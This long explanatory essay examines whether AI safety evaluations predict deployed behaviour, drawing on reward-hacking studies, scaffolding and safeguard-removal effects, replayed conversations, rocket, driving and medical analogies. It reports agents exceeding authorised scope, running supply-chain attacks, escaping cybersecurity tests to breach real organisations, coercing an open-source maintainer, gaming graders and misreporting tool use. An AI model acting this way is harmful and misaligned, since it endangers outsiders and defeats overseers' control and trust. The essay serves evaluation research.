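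According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the harmful behaviour had a narrow trigger. On tests that did not involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, the model was no worse than the ordinary Claude Opus. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to "go rogue" and escape to the open internet. The researchers could get it to do both by saying they would grade its work and making a grader clearly visible in its surroundings.

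In 2025, Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it also became harmful in unrelated conversations, for example by suggesting that a bored user try random expired medicines. A failure on one kind of task can therefore be a sign of much wider problems, though it can also be confined to similar tasks. Evaluators can't tell which from the score on the original task, so they have to vary the setting.

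*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) supports part of Anthropic's finding with evidence from other models. Researchers gave models different beliefs about what a grader rewards and measured how far the models' behaviour followed those beliefs. Training that rewarded cheating made gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 more responsive to these beliefs. The documents that conveyed the beliefs never mentioned the specific tricks the models had learned, so the models seem to have acquired a broader tendency to satisfy the grader.

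Astral Codex Ten summarises an explanation for the split proposed by the pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist. He distinguishes reflexes, such as a clickbait writing style, from multi-step plans for reaching a goal. He argues that a reflex carries over from training to ordinary use even where it achieves nothing. An elaborate hack is a plan for passing one particular benchmark, so a model has no reason to attempt it while answering emails. His evidence is that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, which have both cheated on benchmarks, show only irritating habits in his own daily work. One person's experience cannot rule out rare misbehaviour.

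Deleting a labelled folder is more a reflex than a plan, so on this theory a model that does it in a test should also do it on customers' machines. But Hsu and Arnesen's results fit this division between reflexes and plans poorly. Heeding a warning takes no elaborate plan, yet how the models treated one depended on what they took the test to reward.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested distinguishing instead between training tasks with automated graders, which a model can hack, and those with looser, rubric-based grading, which a model can only flatter or game. If models treat people like the looser graders, their misbehaviour in ordinary use will be subtler than hacking, and test scenarios designed to detect hacking will miss it.

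### When real work looks like a test

Failures in front of a visible grader may be more than artefacts of testing, because live operation has graders too. Programmers routinely ask an agent to change code until automated checks pass. OpenAI defines reward-seeking as behaviour that depends on what a model believes its grader rewards, and it counts a monitor in deployment as a grader. A model like the one Qi and colleagues trained might be safe in a general chat application and dangerous in a job where a dashboard scores its work. If a customer's dashboard rated the coding agent by the disk space it freed, a test with the same kind of score would be closer to that customer's use than a test without one.

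A model can also mistake real work for a test. In Needham and colleagues' study, all the models overestimated how often they were looking at a test. Hsu and Arnesen's agents remarked on an evaluation in up to 23.5% of real cases. Such remarks appear to be far rarer in ordinary traffic. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of sampled internal Codex conversations and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT turns. The studies used different models and measures, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Hsu and Arnesen also looked only at situations like those in their test, and a warning in the middle of a task may make a model suspect a test wherever the warning appears. If so, models suspect a test most often in situations where a wrong guess about the aim would do damage.

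Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) documents real harm by Claude models in a setting they had been told was artificial. In four cases, the models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, which Anthropic ran with some safeguards switched off. The instructions said that the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. ITmedia adds that in one case a real website had the same name as the fictional target.

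ITmedia reports that Anthropic, in its first analysis, blamed the design of the tests and two tendencies in the models. One was motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets contrary evidence to fit its first hypothesis. The other was recklessness, a willingness to take potentially harmful steps to finish a task. Neither tendency is limited to cybersecurity tests. For example, a customer might mistakenly tell the coding agent that a server is only a copy. An agent that still believes this after finding today's invoices on the disk is dangerous, even if it would have been careful on a server it knew to be real.

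These incidents appear to be rare. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training, and found no other case as severe. The larger search may have missed some, however. The original search missed one of the four incidents, and the larger one also relied on Claude to review the transcripts that an automated scan flagged.

In at least one well-known case outside testing, an autonomous agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. He had rejected the agent's code change, and the attack was meant to make him reverse the decision. Anthropic calls this a real-world warning sign. It shows that agents sometimes try to coerce people in situations no evaluator set up, though one case can't establish how often this happens.

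Evaluators can check whether a failure is an artefact of the test by removing the features that make the scenario look like a test and seeing whether the behaviour persists. They also need to measure how much the scenario still looks like a test. Anthropic uses a "realism win rate" for this. An AI judge sees pairs of transcripts, one from the test and one from real use, and tries to pick out the test. The win rate is the share of pairs the judge gets wrong, so a test that the judge could not tell from real use would score about 50%.

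A high score makes it less likely that the tested model recognized the scenario as artificial, but the model may notice something that the judge misses. OpenAI warns that a setting that seems realistic to one generation of models may seem artificial to the next. Even a deployment simulation, in which a model continues a recorded real task, can seem artificial if the simulated tools give inconsistent answers.

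In the backups scenario, evaluators could replace the dummy files with a realistic company server and leave the note unchanged. If the agent then stopped deleting the folder, the 12 deletions would probably be an artefact of the sandbox, at least for customers whose servers look ordinary. If it still deleted the folder, its failure to heed the note would be harder to attribute to the test.

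## AI tests with a different set-up or with safeguards switched off

Making a test realistic doesn't help if evaluators are testing a different system from the one that customers use. In *Barnes*, the expert experimented on a race car without the engine mounts that were supposed to prevent the accident. AI evaluators often do something similar, sometimes for convenience and sometimes on purpose. The coding agent that deleted the backups might differ from the product in any of these ways:

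| What can differ | In the sandbox | In the product |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A pre-release version | A later version with more training |
| Instructions | "Free disk space" | The same, plus the customer's own rules |
| Tools and access | One dummy disk | Every server the customer connects |
| Answer format | The model picks from listed options | The model writes freely or acts |
| Surrounding software | One copy of the model does the whole job | Several copies each do part of it |
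| Refusal training | Reduced | Complete |
| Classifiers | Off | On |

Refusal training teaches a model to decline dangerous requests. A classifier is a separate program, often a smaller AI model, that scans the main model's inputs or outputs and blocks those that look dangerous. Computing budgets can differ too. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising the usual limit on an agent's computing changes how capable the agent appears.

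### Scaffolds and answer formats

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how much a scaffold, the software around a model, affects safety scores. It tested six models, in the versions available in February 2026, on four benchmarks for social bias, false beliefs, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and poor judgement about which requests to refuse. Each model answered the same questions directly and through three scaffolds, for a total of 60,112 scored answers.

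In the first scaffold, ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools. In the second, a copy of the model criticises the model's first answer, and the model may then revise it. Each of these two scaffolds lowered the average safety score by 0.8 percentage points, within the two-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as negligible. The third scaffold, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, gives each part to a separate copy of the model and combines their answers. It lowered the average safety score by 7.3 points, or about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

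Most of the questions were multiple-choice, and map-reduce tended to drop the answer options when it split the questions up. Gringras checked 150 questions before and after splitting. Option labels appeared in 75 of the originals but in no more than five of the parts sent to any one position in the chain. The copies therefore mostly answered open questions, and the final step had to match their answers to the listed options. At least some of the drop may reflect this change to the task rather than less safe behaviour.

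In a smaller experiment with five models, changing questions from multiple-choice to open-ended raised the safety score by 4.8 points for bias and 19.6 points for sycophancy. The model with the best sycophancy score also changed, from GPT-5.2 to Claude Opus 4.6. But a program scored the multiple-choice answers and an AI judge scored the open-ended ones, so part of the difference may come from the scoring.

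A score can be so low that it would still be bad after a correction of this size. When the six models answered the multiple-choice sycophancy questions directly, they resisted the user's opinion in only 33.8% of their answers. Adding 19.6 points would still leave nearly half the answers sycophantic. A product that narrowly failed a bias test would be harder to judge, because a difference of five points could change the verdict.

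Individual models also differed widely from the averages. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised the score of Meta's Llama 4 by 18.8. Evaluators therefore can't test a bare model and apply a standard correction for the scaffold. Gringras concludes that they need to test each configuration separately. The scaffolds in the main study were simple versions built for the experiment, so commercial ones might have larger or smaller effects.

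Suppose the deployed coding agent uses one copy of the model to list folders by size and another to delete the largest. If the first copy passes on only names and sizes, the second never sees the note about backups. The agent would then delete the folder even if the model follows every note it reads, and a test of the model alone would miss the danger. A different product might have a second copy check each deletion against the folder's contents, which could keep customers safe even though the model failed the test.

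### Why evaluators switch safeguards off

If a classifier blocks an attack during a test, evaluators learn about the classifier but not whether the model could have completed the attack. They want to know this because a user may get around the safeguards, or a thief may copy the model and run it without them. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) explains that evaluators relax selected controls to observe behaviour that the controls would otherwise suppress.

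In December 2026, AISI published results from its Zero Energy test, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI instructed the models to take control of part of the network. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

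The test was easier than a real attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, that no human defenders were watching and that one Windows protection was off. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

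But Haigh also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. One reason he gave, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, is that many real networks are less secure than the simulated one. Zero Energy was easier than real life in some respects and harder in others, so a success there doesn't support the one-way inference that a valve stuck in an empty pipe does.

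OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public one had stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. That is a fair objection to calling the product dangerous based on this test alone, but it doesn't affect the finding about what the model can do without those stricter safeguards. The remaining question is how well the safeguards work.

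Outsiders can't always check whether a model's safeguards work. Before the release of GPT-5.5, OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with the model's safeguards, and that outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) they had verified. But *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (Transformer, 2026) reports that AISI could not test the final version properly, and concludes that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the model was safe to release. The lack of a proper test is not evidence that the safeguards fail.

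Which safeguard the evaluators removed also matters. Switching off a classifier leaves the model unchanged, so evaluators can switch the classifier back on, repeat the test and see what it fails to block. Reducing refusal training changes the model itself, and the experiment with insecure code showed that training on a narrow task can affect a model's behaviour much more widely. A model with reduced refusals may therefore misbehave in ways that the released model would not, even if all the released model's classifiers were off.

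### Attacks that nobody requested

The models in Zero Energy attacked because they were instructed to. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) studied for AISI whether models would attack targets nobody had authorised.

Researchers gave a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra difficult security exercises. The instructions named the networks it was allowed to attack. Another AI model made up the response to every command, so no real systems were at risk. In most scenarios the model being tested also received a summary of earlier attempts, all of which had failed, and it appeared to have internet access. The researchers had an AI model write 100 scenarios, ran each one five times and switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers.

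The worst outcome was a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker puts malicious code into software that the target relies on. GPT-6 Astra carried out one in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 never did, though it was tested in fewer scenarios. Some runs reached their limit while the model was still preparing an attack, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

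That headline is accurate only for a smaller experiment. In the main test, the instructions listed what the model could attack but did not explicitly rule out everything else. For the smaller experiment, the researchers took the ten scenarios that had provoked the most misconduct in early testing and added one sentence: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. If a product's standard instructions included a sentence like this, the 29.2% figure would probably greatly overstate its failure rate, even in similar exercises. But the four remaining attacks are the clearest breaches, because the instructions explicitly ruled them out.

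The test also had no person to answer the agent's questions. In those ten scenarios, without the extra sentence, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission in 82% of runs. Each time, an automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval. A human supervisor could have said no, so the result is more relevant to customers who leave agents to work unattended.

Souly and colleagues believe the model may have carried out some of the attacks because it suspected it was in a simulation. They still find its behaviour concerning, partly because it sometimes attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real.

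They also write that OpenAI's safeguards would probably have blocked much of this behaviour, but they didn't measure how much. To a first approximation:

rate of attacks that get through = rate of attempted attacks × share of attempts that the safeguards miss

If the classifiers stopped 95% of attempts, the 29.2% rate would fall to about 1.5%. However, an agent may try again after a block, and GPT-6 Astra sometimes retried under new identities when a simulated person rejected its code. An agent with five tries, each with an independent 5% chance of getting through, would succeed at least once about 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵), which would make the overall rate about 6.6%. A safeguard that ends the session at the first block would prevent these retries, so evaluators need to test safeguards over whole tasks as well as on single actions.

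OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 flags for Astra, about one in 1,600 tasks, and 73 for Sol.

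Both rankings could be right, because the two tests used such different situations. OpenAI simulated its staff's coding work, while AISI used very hard security exercises in which everything had already failed. OpenAI's comparison is more relevant to a company choosing a coding assistant, and AISI's to one planning its own security exercises. Some of the behavior flagged in the coding tasks was still serious. In one task, GPT-6 Astra modified a script to bypass a safeguard on a live system.

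### Tests that reached real organisations

AISI based its scenarios on real incidents. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that autonomous AI agents had broken into its systems. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own and had escaped from an internal cybersecurity evaluation. For this evaluation, OpenAI had used models that refused fewer cybersecurity requests. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the agents had also breached OpenAI's internal systems and built their own message board.

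AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes another incident later that month, during 122 runs of a security exercise with seven models. AISI had disabled the developers' cyber classifiers and given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

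| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the actions in the first row came from one agent's sustained activity, and that agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. The nine failures in 43 runs were therefore not independent, and fewer runs might have gone wrong if they had been isolated from each other.

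Once the agents were acting on the open internet, their runs were no longer offline tests, whatever the evaluators had intended. The agents at Hugging Face caused real harm, and those at AISI took harmful action against real people. Neither conclusion depends on showing that test results carry over to deployment. That does need to be shown when someone uses these incidents to judge a product with its safeguards on.

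### What the incidents prove about the public product

AISI says that the models it tested were not commercially available in those configurations, and that there was no clear indication of similar activity outside tests. The programmer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no classifiers had attacked real targets. He was more surprised that AISI had not restricted their network access.

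The exercise was also flawed. OpenAI points out that nobody had told the agents how they could and could not use the internet. AISI adds that in some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the task.

The models themselves contributed to what happened, so these conditions can't be the whole explanation. Five other models completed 44 runs without an unauthorised action, although some may have lacked the skill to get that far. AISI also reports that agents sometimes went out of bounds even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the exercise properly. It remains unclear how often the released versions would do anything similar, and AISI says it cannot yet estimate this for other settings.

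### Testing and internal use as forms of deployment

The incidents can also be read as failures of deployment in their own right. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had made the basic argument in January 2025 in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. Testing before release works well for cars and toys because the main danger is to the buyer, but a powerful AI model can harm outsiders before anyone can buy it. Employees may misuse it in secret, agents may pursue goals that nobody intended while the company is training or using them, and thieves may steal the model.

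Even a model nobody is running can be a hazard because it could be stolen, much like the mine trucks parked with their keys inside. METR accepts that testing before release can prevent many harms, but it objects to treating an unreleased model as completely safe.

METR wrote this a year and a half before agents broke into Hugging Face. The incidents of 2026 support its view that a model can harm outsiders before release, though they happened during tests rather than in employees' everyday work. AISI similarly concluded from its own incident that harm can come from agents used in internal research or given privileged access, as well as from people who misuse public models. The incidents are direct evidence of risk for a developer or evaluator who runs models with safeguards off, because the system that failed was the one in use, in that same condition.

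Everyday internal use can also reveal behaviour that tests miss. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before it let agents based on Claude Mythos Preview work more widely inside the company. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most concerning behaviour appeared only after this review, in monitored internal use. Long tasks on connected systems had been hard to test in 24 hours.

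Evaluators can observe an unprotected model and still protect outsiders. Lu recommends relaxing safeguards only inside the sandbox and keeping a second barrier around it that the agent can't change. AISI has since started requiring a specific justification for giving agents internet access, and is adding monitoring that can block actions as they happen. With such a barrier in place, a bad result still shows what the model will do without its usual safeguards, but it need not harm anyone outside.

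The coding agent's developer might have to reach different conclusions about two uses of the same agent. Suppose customers get a version that can't delete anything without a person's approval, while the developer's own engineers let the agent clean company servers unsupervised. The 12 deletions in the sandbox would then be only weak evidence of danger to customers, but a good reason to remove the agent's permission to delete files on those servers.

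## Replays of recorded use, silent trials and limited live use

Evaluators can build a test from real use by recording what a system encounters in live operation and feeding the recording to the same system again, or to its successor. When a system fails a test, a common doubt is whether the situation would ever come up in real use. A replay settles that doubt because the situation was recorded there.

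### The Ariane 5 replay

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software that had no purpose after lift-off.

Two identical units, called inertial reference systems, measured the rocket's orientation and movement. Both ran a routine for aligning their sensors before launch. The routine came from Ariane 4, where it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that a countdown could restart quickly after a late hold. Ariane 5 didn't need this, but the engineers left the routine as it was. It converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number grew too large and the conversion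 failed. The backup unit shut down, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later. The main computer then processed the active unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

After the accident, investigators ran the units' software on a computer using the trajectory recorded during the flight, and the software failed in the same way. This showed that the fault could have destroyed the rocket. The investigators confirmed that it did by reading the memory of both units, which they had recovered from the debris.

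The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found that a ground test of the inertial reference units with simulated acceleration signals for the predicted flight would have exposed the fault, but nobody ran one before the launch. The specification for the units left out Ariane 5's trajectory, and when engineers simulated complete flights, they replaced the real units with software models. Replaying Ariane 4 flights wouldn't have exposed the fault, because the value that overflowed stayed within its limit on Ariane 4's trajectory.

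If engineers had run the right test and seen the software fail, they could have been almost certain that the rocket would be lost. The test would have used the same software that was on board, every launch would follow a similar trajectory, and the backup ran the same program. The test would also have matched the flight up to the moment of failure, because the units worked normally until then and did not push the rocket off its predicted path.

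### Replaying conversations with a new model

AI developers have recordings of another kind, the conversations that users had with earlier models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues at OpenAI used them to forecast how often a new model would misbehave. Their method, deployment simulation, works as follows:

1. Remove identifying information from recent conversations with the current model and draw a random sample.
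2. Keep each conversation up to one of the user's messages and discard everything after it.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
5. Have another AI model, with fixed grading instructions, label each reply. The share of replies with a given misbehaviour is the forecast.
6. After the release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare.

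The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were forms of unsafe content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as lying about what a tool had returned.

Some of the simulation's bad results closely matched behavior after release. GPT-5.2 had lied about its tools in 65 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation forecast a rate of 198 for GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 207. Other bad results were false alarms. The simulation forecast that GPT-5.4 would conceal uncertainty in 339 of every 100,000 replies, up from 244 for its predecessor, but the actual rate was 247.

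The researchers compared deployment simulation with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of some misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next and both methods could make a prediction. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%). Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where no model had failed any prompt, so the test could not distinguish between the models. The gap narrows when smaller changes are included, with deployment simulation correct in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

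The difficult prompts were also a very poor guide to how common failures were in real use. GPT-5.4 failed 21.0% of the harassment prompts, but only 0.063% of its real replies contained harassment, so the test rate was about 330 times the real rate. For violent content, the rates were 16.9% and 0.014%, a ratio of about 1,200. As with scaffolds, no standard correction would work for every category. For non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 failed none of the prompts but still misbehaved in 11 of every 100,000 real replies.

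Replayed conversations also look much less like tests. The researchers had GPT-5.2 read transcripts of its own work and say which came from evaluations. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of conventional tests as evaluations, but also 5.38% of real conversations. The researchers also measured how often the model's reasoning mentioned an alignment test and how often it considered oversight or grading. On all three measures, the rates for replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones. A bad result in a replay is therefore less likely to come from a model misjudging the purpose of a test, as Hsu and Arnesen's agents did with warnings.

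### Forecasts fixed before anyone saw the outcome

Most of these comparisons look back at releases whose outcomes OpenAI already had. The GPT-5.4 comparison was stricter. The researchers registered their forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The researchers therefore could not have fitted the new forecasts to the results.

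On average, these forecasts scored no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2, though they were closer in 11 of the 20 categories. They were more useful in the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where they were closer in eight. A developer would care most about the categories that changed, but could not know in advance which they were.

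The largest forecasting error concerned what the researchers call calculator hacking, in which the model used its web browser tool as a calculator but behaved as though it had run a search. The behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1, when nobody was tracking it. The researchers' automated search later found it in replayed conversations, so a simulation before the release would have revealed it. For GPT-5.4, however, they forecast that the rate would fall from 11 to 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies. It rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

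To find the source of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 continue its own conversations from after its release. The model and the conversations were the same, so any difference from its real behaviour had to come from the replay's set-up. Most of the largest errors remained. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the replayed replies and the software that served real users, which they say they have since fixed. Without that difference, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

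### What the replayed conversations left out

The sample came only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out temporary chats, employees' conversations, business accounts on ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding tool Codex and everything sent through the interface that other companies build on. They also left out conversations with file attachments, so a low rate of fabricated facts in this sample is weak evidence of how often a model would fabricate facts for a lawyer who uploads contracts.

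GPT-5.4 continued conversations in which GPT-5.2 had written all the previous replies, so the users had been reacting to GPT-5.2. A replay that adds only one reply from the new model may miss it gradually encouraging a lonely user to depend on it. The forecast for unhealthy emotional reliance was too low, at 10.6 cases per 100,000 replies against 32.1 after release, though the researchers did not establish that this limitation was the reason. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their estimates.

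Samples of conversations can also miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a one in ten chance of appearing in a sample of a million. For such cases, the researchers recommend other tests, including ones that deliberately oversample dangerous situations and then correct for the resulting bias.

Outside evaluators don't have OpenAI's logs, so the researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Using these conversations, they correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. The estimated rates were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's own recent data. That accuracy would be enough to notice a large increase in some misbehaviour, but not to decide whether a product is slightly above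 or below a limit.

A high failure rate in a good replay is better evidence of danger than the same rate in a constructed scenario, because the situations that trigger the failure appear about as often as they do in real use. But the rate doesn't measure harm, since graders count a reply with an invented fact once, whether the user checked the fact or relied on it to choose a medicine.

### When the system's actions change what comes next

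Deployment simulation stops after one reply, but a self-driving car or a coding agent acts many times in a row, and each action changes what it faces next. A recording therefore soon stops matching what the system would have encountered.

Developers of self-driving cars distinguish open-loop tests from closed-loop tests. In an open-loop test, a driving model receives recorded camera images and plans a path, but the plan has no effect on the next image. In a closed-loop test, a simulator moves the car along the planned path and shows the model what it would see from there. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that open-loop tests cannot measure how errors accumulate or whether a model recovers from them.

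In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters for ordinary turns at junctions. On NAVSIM, a widely used open-loop benchmark that scores four-second plans, four leading models succeeded on 86 to 95% of turns. In three closed-loop simulators built from recordings of real streets, the same models passed only 9 to 68%, even though the rule for passing was more lenient. The car usually failed by leaving the road, hitting something beside it, stalling or never taking the turn, and most failures were unrelated to traffic.

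Every NAVSIM image shows the view from about where a human driver put the car. If a model plans a turn slightly too wide, its score drops a little, but the next image still comes from a human driver's position. In a closed-loop test, where the car follows the model's plans, the same error leaves the car pointing a little the wrong way. The next view is then less like the ones the model learned from, and the next plan may be worse.

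To test this explanation, Gao and colleagues reran turns that three models normally passed, but rotated the car by 4° as it entered the junction. Depending on the model, a fifth to a third of the turns then failed, though only when the car was rotated to one particular side. Moving the car sideways by 5 centimetres made almost no difference. For 71 turns that models had failed, they also corrected each plan by the car's heading error, which was typically less than 2°. With this correction, 36 of the turns passed, compared with three when corrections of the same size were made in a random direction.

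In this case the recorded data gave a misleadingly good result, but open-loop tests can produce false alarms too. The older tests measure how far a plan departs from the human driver's path. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that this often penalises valid alternatives. A model that passes a parked van on the other side from the human driver gets a bad score for driving that may be safe. A model may also correct a poor plan a moment later. Gao and colleagues saw this on straight roads, where most models steered back after drifting.

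*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared the published scores of seven driving models. The rank correlation between path error and closed-loop driving score was −0.36, where −1 would mean that models closer to the human path always scored higher. With only seven models, chance could easily produce such a weak relationship. UniAD had the smallest path error and a driving score of 37.7, while Hydra-NeXt strayed further from the human path and scored 65.9.

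Better scoring helps offline tests predict closed-loop driving. NAVSIM scores a plan on whether it would cause a collision or leave the road, and on how much progress the car would make. For eight models, the rank correlation between this score and closed-loop performance was 0.90, though some models ranked differently on the two. SafeDrive had the best ratings for avoiding collisions and staying on the road but came fifth in closed loop, which Wang and colleagues attribute to penalties for driving too slowly. They describe a "snowball effect", in which being slightly slow for four seconds barely lowers a car's NAVSIM score, but over a whole route the same slowness may cause the car to miss a green light, fall behind and run out of time.

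Recorded traffic creates another problem, because the other cars follow their original paths whatever the tested car does. According to Wang and colleagues, this makes cutting in front of another car look safer than it is, since that car never has to brake or swerve. Some newer tests still have this limitation. *DriveE2E* (2025), for example, shows the model images from its own position, but the surrounding vehicles still follow recorded paths.

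The reverse problem arises when the tested driver is a recording. One of the simulators that Gao and colleagues used adds vehicles that were not on the original road and steers some of them towards the tested car. When they replayed the original human drives in it, the drives scored 0.88 out of 1 without the added vehicles and 0.15 with them. The lower score is not evidence that the human drivers were unsafe, because the recordings could not react to the added vehicles.

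A closed-loop failure doesn't prove that a model is dangerous on the road either. The model WA-JEPA passed 68% of turns in one simulator and 9% in another. Five of the models were tested in a simulator on which their developers had trained them or reported results. They passed an average of 64% of turns there and 36% elsewhere. Some failures may therefore reflect an unfamiliar simulator instead of poor driving, although Gao and colleagues found that flaws in the simulated images did not explain the failures they examined. The replayed human drives passed 88 to 100% of the turns, so a car could make them. Because a replay doesn't use the images, this result can't establish whether they were good enough for a model.

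### Simulating the rest of the computer

OpenAI had the same difficulty when it applied deployment simulation to coding agents. An agent may run hundreds of commands in a task, and if it runs one that the original agent did not, the recording contains no result for it. Letting an unreleased model run its commands on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

The researchers therefore had a second AI model simulate the computer's responses. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past commands and responses, and read-only access to network services. They drew on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex. A third model judged realism, and the simulation's win rate was 11.6% without these aids and 49.5% with all of them.

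A simulator's response can be believable but wrong. Suppose the backups agent, in a replayed session, deletes a folder that the original agent had left alone. The simulated server might report that the deletion worked, while the real one would have refused it for lack of permission. The replay would correctly show that the agent tries to delete labelled backups in situations customers create, but not that a customer would have lost data, because the simulator may not have had the real server's permissions.

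### Silent trials in medicine

A silent trial uses live inputs rather than a recording that could go out of date. According to *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, silent trials in medicine take place in the clinic where the model is meant to work. In *Artificial intelligence in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) argue that the lack of such local evidence on performance, equity and safety is a major gap in what is known about medical AI.

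*The silent trial*, a paper from 2022, describes a model that examined scans of children's kidneys for obstruction. The developers had data on 1,643 kidneys and set aside a random fifth to test the model. They then ran it silently on 523 kidneys from new patients:

| | Recorded data set aside | Silent trial |
|---|---|---|
| Obstructed kidneys flagged | 92% | 100% |
| Unobstructed kidneys cleared | 69% | 0% |
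| AUROC | 90% | 50% |

The AUROC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen obstructed kidney a higher score than a randomly chosen unobstructed one. The model's AUROC was 50%, which is no better than chance. It flagged every kidney in the trial, including the 387 that were not obstructed.

The patients in the silent trial clearly differed from those in the recorded data. For example, 26% of the kidneys in the trial were obstructed, compared with 11% in the original data. This difference alone can't explain the drop, because none of the three measures depends directly on how common obstruction is. The developers used the trial to check for bias and changes in the data, and to improve the model before any clinician relied on it.

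Here a bad result is very strong evidence about accuracy in use, because the hospital tested the model it meant to use on its own patients, and the failures were not rare. If staff had switched the display on that day, they would have seen a warning for every child.

The loss of accuracy is often much smaller. *From prediction to practice* describes a model that predicted which patients would miss an MRI appointment. Its AUROC was 0.65 on recorded data and 0.61 in a silent trial of 5,882 appointments over 13 months. The researchers attributed part of the drop to changes in the appointments. The model had relied most heavily on whether staff had left the reason for the scan blank. Staff left it blank for about 13 to 15% of appointments between 2015 and 2019, but for only 5 to 6% by the time the hospital acted on the predictions. Similar changes can make the results of a silent trial out of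 date.

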